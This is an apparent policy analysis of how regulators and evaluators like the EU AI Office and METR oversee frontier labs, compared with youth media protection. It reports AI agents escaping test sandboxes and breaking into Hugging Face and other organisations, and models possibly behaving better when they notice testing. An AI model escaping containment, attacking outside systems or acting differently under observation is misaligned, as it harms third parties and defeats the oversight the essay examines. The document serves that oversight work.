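In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models escaped by exploiting weaknesses in that environment, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, through a previously unknown flaw. Claude also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic told the US Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration explained these incidents better than misaligned goals did, but later walked the letter back, according to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

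Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security (including whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of), evaluation by outsiders, and the monitoring of how people use the models.

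On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was "currently assessing the replies". If proceedings open in January, they will begin about six months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act does not cover what happened. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption clearly applies and that lawmakers never foresaw agents escaping from tests. He calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer has put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the dispute, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test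 over lab incidents* (2026) first reported.

An unnamed Commission official said that the Commission won't enforce the act during testing, but that the act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The incident at Hugging Face also affected customers in the EU.

The act's exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. The attack on Hugging Face does not fit that definition well, even though it targeted a real company, because nobody intended the agents to carry it out. Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from "the development" of those models as well as from their use, which would make little sense if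 everything before release were exempt.

Article 55 works best for a model that the developer later releases. In August Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal model it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A developer could argue that it has no duties for a model it never puts on the market. But one of the act's recitals exempts a model used purely for internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are unaffected. A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products might not qualify for that exemption.

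OpenAI could also point out that its models broke into Hugging Face in July, when the rules already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Commission could answer that weak containment was a continuing failure that lasted into August, but it would have to prove that.

Scannell's reading serves a good purpose, because a university or start-up should be able to train an experimental model without first satisfying a regulator, and most experiments endanger nobody. But the official's position is a poor compromise even if the courts accept it. If an agent broke out of its test environment and staff stopped it minutes before it reached another company, the containment failure would be the same as in the Hugging Face case, yet the AI Office would have no power over it because nothing had happened on the EU market. The scientific panel told Virkkunen in October that leading laboratories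 had inadequate security and safety practices, and its members feared that many incidents go unreported. A regulator that had to wait for damage outside the laboratory would not learn of those incidents.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has no legal powers, but several developers have let it examine risks inside their companies. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and published the results as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It has also reviewed the risk reports that Anthropic publishes about its own models.

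Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July. One section deals with misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. It defends this rating with a chain of eight claims, starting with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.

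METR's review of this section came out on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers did not have the deeper access that Anthropic had since promised to outside evaluators. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it altogether, but did neither. METR changed only minor points after Anthropic commented.

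Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

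The reason METR gave matters more than the rating. If a model is safe because its safeguards work, the next one may be safe too, provided the safeguards still hold. But if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, that reassurance lasts only until a more capable model arrives, perhaps a few months later. The ICO also relied on documents when it reviewed My AI, but it took no view on whether Snap's conclusions were right. METR did assess Anthropic's conclusion, and judged it probably right but based on weak evidence.

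METR has reviewed a second kind of risk, that AI models could automate research and development and so speed up AI progress beyond people's ability to oversee it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in the February report that the risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from models in use in mid-July had been low. METR also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

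| Review by METR | What it could use | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research | The report and some non-public material | The report did not adequately support "very low" |
| August report, misalignment | The internal report only | Probably low, mainly because of limited capabilities |
| August report, automated research | The internal report and extensive non-public data | Low, but the early warning threshold may have been crossed |

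Greater access came with limits on what METR could publish. Alongside the November review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

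That is a legitimate reason, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could speed up everyone else's. But readers of the November study have to trust METR about most of the important evidence, whereas readers of the October review could check METR's reasoning against a public version of the same report. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality would solve part of this problem by reading the redacted passages on the public's behalf, though the public would still have to trust the regulator.

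METR negotiated one useful safeguard, the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Without such a right, readers cannot tell whether a review is complete or its most damaging findings have been removed.

A veto is more harmful than a redaction because readers can't see that anything was removed. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews and three are damning. If the companies veto two of the three, the public sees eight reviews with only one damning, so the apparent share falls from 30% to 12.5% even though everything published is true. Evaluators could announce each review when they begin it, so that people notice if it never appears.

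### Evaluators without authority

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

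*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts staff of AI laboratories. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to decline an audit. He also considers METR too small for the task, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

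METR's record partly answers the concern that it is too close to Anthropic. In both February and October, it said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was weaker than its conclusions required, which a captured evaluator would have avoided. Some closeness may also be unavoidable while so few people can do this work. But whatever its integrity, METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, because Anthropic can end their arrangement after an unwelcome report, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The German system deals with the same difficulty by making recognition of a self-regulatory body depend on the KJM, so the companies that fund the FSM cannot dismiss the regulator that oversees it.

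In a similar arrangement, six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House. The effect of the audits will depend on who sets the standards for them, and when. If a company can choose its auditor before the standards exist, it could pick one that would examine less than others.

American authorities can also demand documents. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Unlike an auditor under the accord, the agency does not need the companies' agreement.

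California considered compulsory audits to protect children but dropped them from Senate Bill 243, its law on companion chatbots. An early version would have required operators to undergo regular audits by a third party. The version the governor signed in October 2025 instead requires them to report annually to the state's suicide prevention office, starting in July 2027, and lets injured users sue. The reports will include how often operators referred users to crisis services. An auditor could have checked whether operators had missed other users who needed help.

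Congress could also override state audit laws. A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress would have pre-empted significant parts of state AI law, according to Mowshowitz. The argument for a single national rule is that a developer can hardly train a separate model for each state. This argument applies less to state audits of companion chatbots for teenagers, because these audits concern one kind of product, and a company can adapt a product far more easily than a model.

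### Seven powers compared

The table sets the EU's AI Act, and other law where it matters, against the experience of the youth protection authorities.

| Power | Does AI law have it? | What the youth protection record suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for documents | Yes, for the Commission since August 2026 | Useful if outsiders can check the claims; TikTok withheld information while it appealed |
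| Test by posing as a user | Yes in practice, since officials can open accounts; the Commission can also demand deeper access | Cheap and good at finding failures, poor at proving safety |
| Approval before release | No; the developer must evaluate the model itself | Works for a game on a disc, goes out of date when a product changes |
| Private certification | Partly; following a code of practice helps a developer show compliance | Can work if the regulator can repeat the test and the approval covers only what the examiner tested |
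| Stop order | Yes; the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The fastest way to get a company to act, as with Replika and ChatGPT in Italy |
| Fine | Yes, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Often arrives years after the violation, and a court may annul it |
| Blocking | No power in the AI Act to make internet providers block a service | Easy to get around, and German courts suspended or annulled several orders |

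AI law is strongest on jurisdiction and access to the product, which were the weakest points of youth protection law. The German authorities spent years arguing over whether they or Cyprus should supervise Pornhub, while the AI Act gives the Commission sole responsibility for enforcing its rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI therefore cannot repeat what happened with the Italian fine, when the case moved to a more lenient country after the company opened an office there. The Commission can also study a model directly, whereas jugendschutz.net could see that Grok had changed but could not find out why.

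The AI Act lets developers rely on an EU code of practice to show that they meet their duties for models with systemic risk. This resembles the failed German draft of 2009, which would have accepted a signed code of conduct as proof. But the AI Act is stricter, since the Commission can still demand documents from a developer that has signed and evaluate its model. The code also calls for independent evaluators to test signatories' riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a developer searches early and finds nobody qualified. That exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it also lets developers benefit from the scarcity.

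The Commission's lack of power to approve models matters less than it seems, because an approval would soon be out of date and an official stamp could make customers less careful. Still, the act leaves a gap between a developer's own evaluation and the Commission's first letter. If developers had to notify the Commission some weeks before releasing a model with major new capabilities, and attach the test results, officials could ask questions while the answers could still influence the release.

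A stop order would also be less effective against dangerous tests of general-purpose AI than it was against Replika in Italy. Replika's conversations with Italian users ended as soon as Luka obeyed the order. If the Commission withdraws a model from the European market because of poor containment, the developer loses sales but can continue the same dangerous test in California, so the order only puts pressure on the developer. An authority would have to stop the test to end the danger, and the Commission official's account of the research exemption suggests that the EU does not intend to try.

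### Risks that no customer can see

Youth protection authorities mostly judge visible harm from products that children already use. One could object that this experience is nearly irrelevant to the gravest AI risks, which may arise inside a laboratory before any customer sees the model. The events of 2026 support this objection. The agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped during tests, and Model 2 never had a public version. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats, 133 million in all. An examiner posing as a 13-year-old or a terrorist would have used the public product and found the filters working.

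To its credit, Anthropic disclosed this gap in its own risk report, but the public learned of it because the company chose to tell them. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that one of Anthropic's two safety frameworks has no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defends that framework as necessary for flexibility.

Delay can also do more damage with general-purpose AI than in youth protection. A youth protection authority that takes a year to inspect a chatbot allows harm during that year, but it can still protect the children who come later. If an agent copies itself to computers outside the developer's control, or a model helps someone release a pathogen, the authority may finish its inspection too late to protect anyone.

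Inspectors fail for the same reasons in youth media protection and AI testing, which is the best answer to the objection. They cannot get access, as when TikTok withheld its records during an appeal, and they depend on the goodwill of companies that can shut them out. They also act late, as in the seven years of proceedings over Pornhub. Any inspector of AI laboratories will face these problems. The people who design AI inspections can learn from the youth protection authorities' mistakes how to draft a power to demand information and who should pay an examiner.

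This answer is convincing about institutions, but it doesn't show that youth protection methods would find a danger inside a laboratory. Unlike a film, which stays the same when a committee watches it, an AI model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its report and concedes that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Even a fully independent inspector with excellent access could therefore wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

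Counting failures is also of limited use when one failure is too many. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 tests a week in which an agent could escape, and each test carries a risk of one in 100,000. Over a year of 52,000 tests, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^52,000 ≈ 41%

An inspector who watched 300 of these tests would almost certainly see no escape. As with chatbot conversations, 300 clean results would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%, which is 1,000 times the actual risk.

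The inspector would learn more from examining the barriers around the tests, for example whether the test computers have any route to the internet, who receives an alert, and how long staff take to shut down an agent. The inspector can test some of this by staging an escape and timing the response. Youth protection also has a tradition of this kind of inspection, though its film ratings are better known. The KJM has assessed age-check systems by asking what each system would have to get wrong for a child to get in, which does not require counting how many teenagers got past it. However, the KJM assessed concepts and did not verify that websites had installed them properly. Anthropic's filters had the same problem, because they existed but did not run on contractors' chats.
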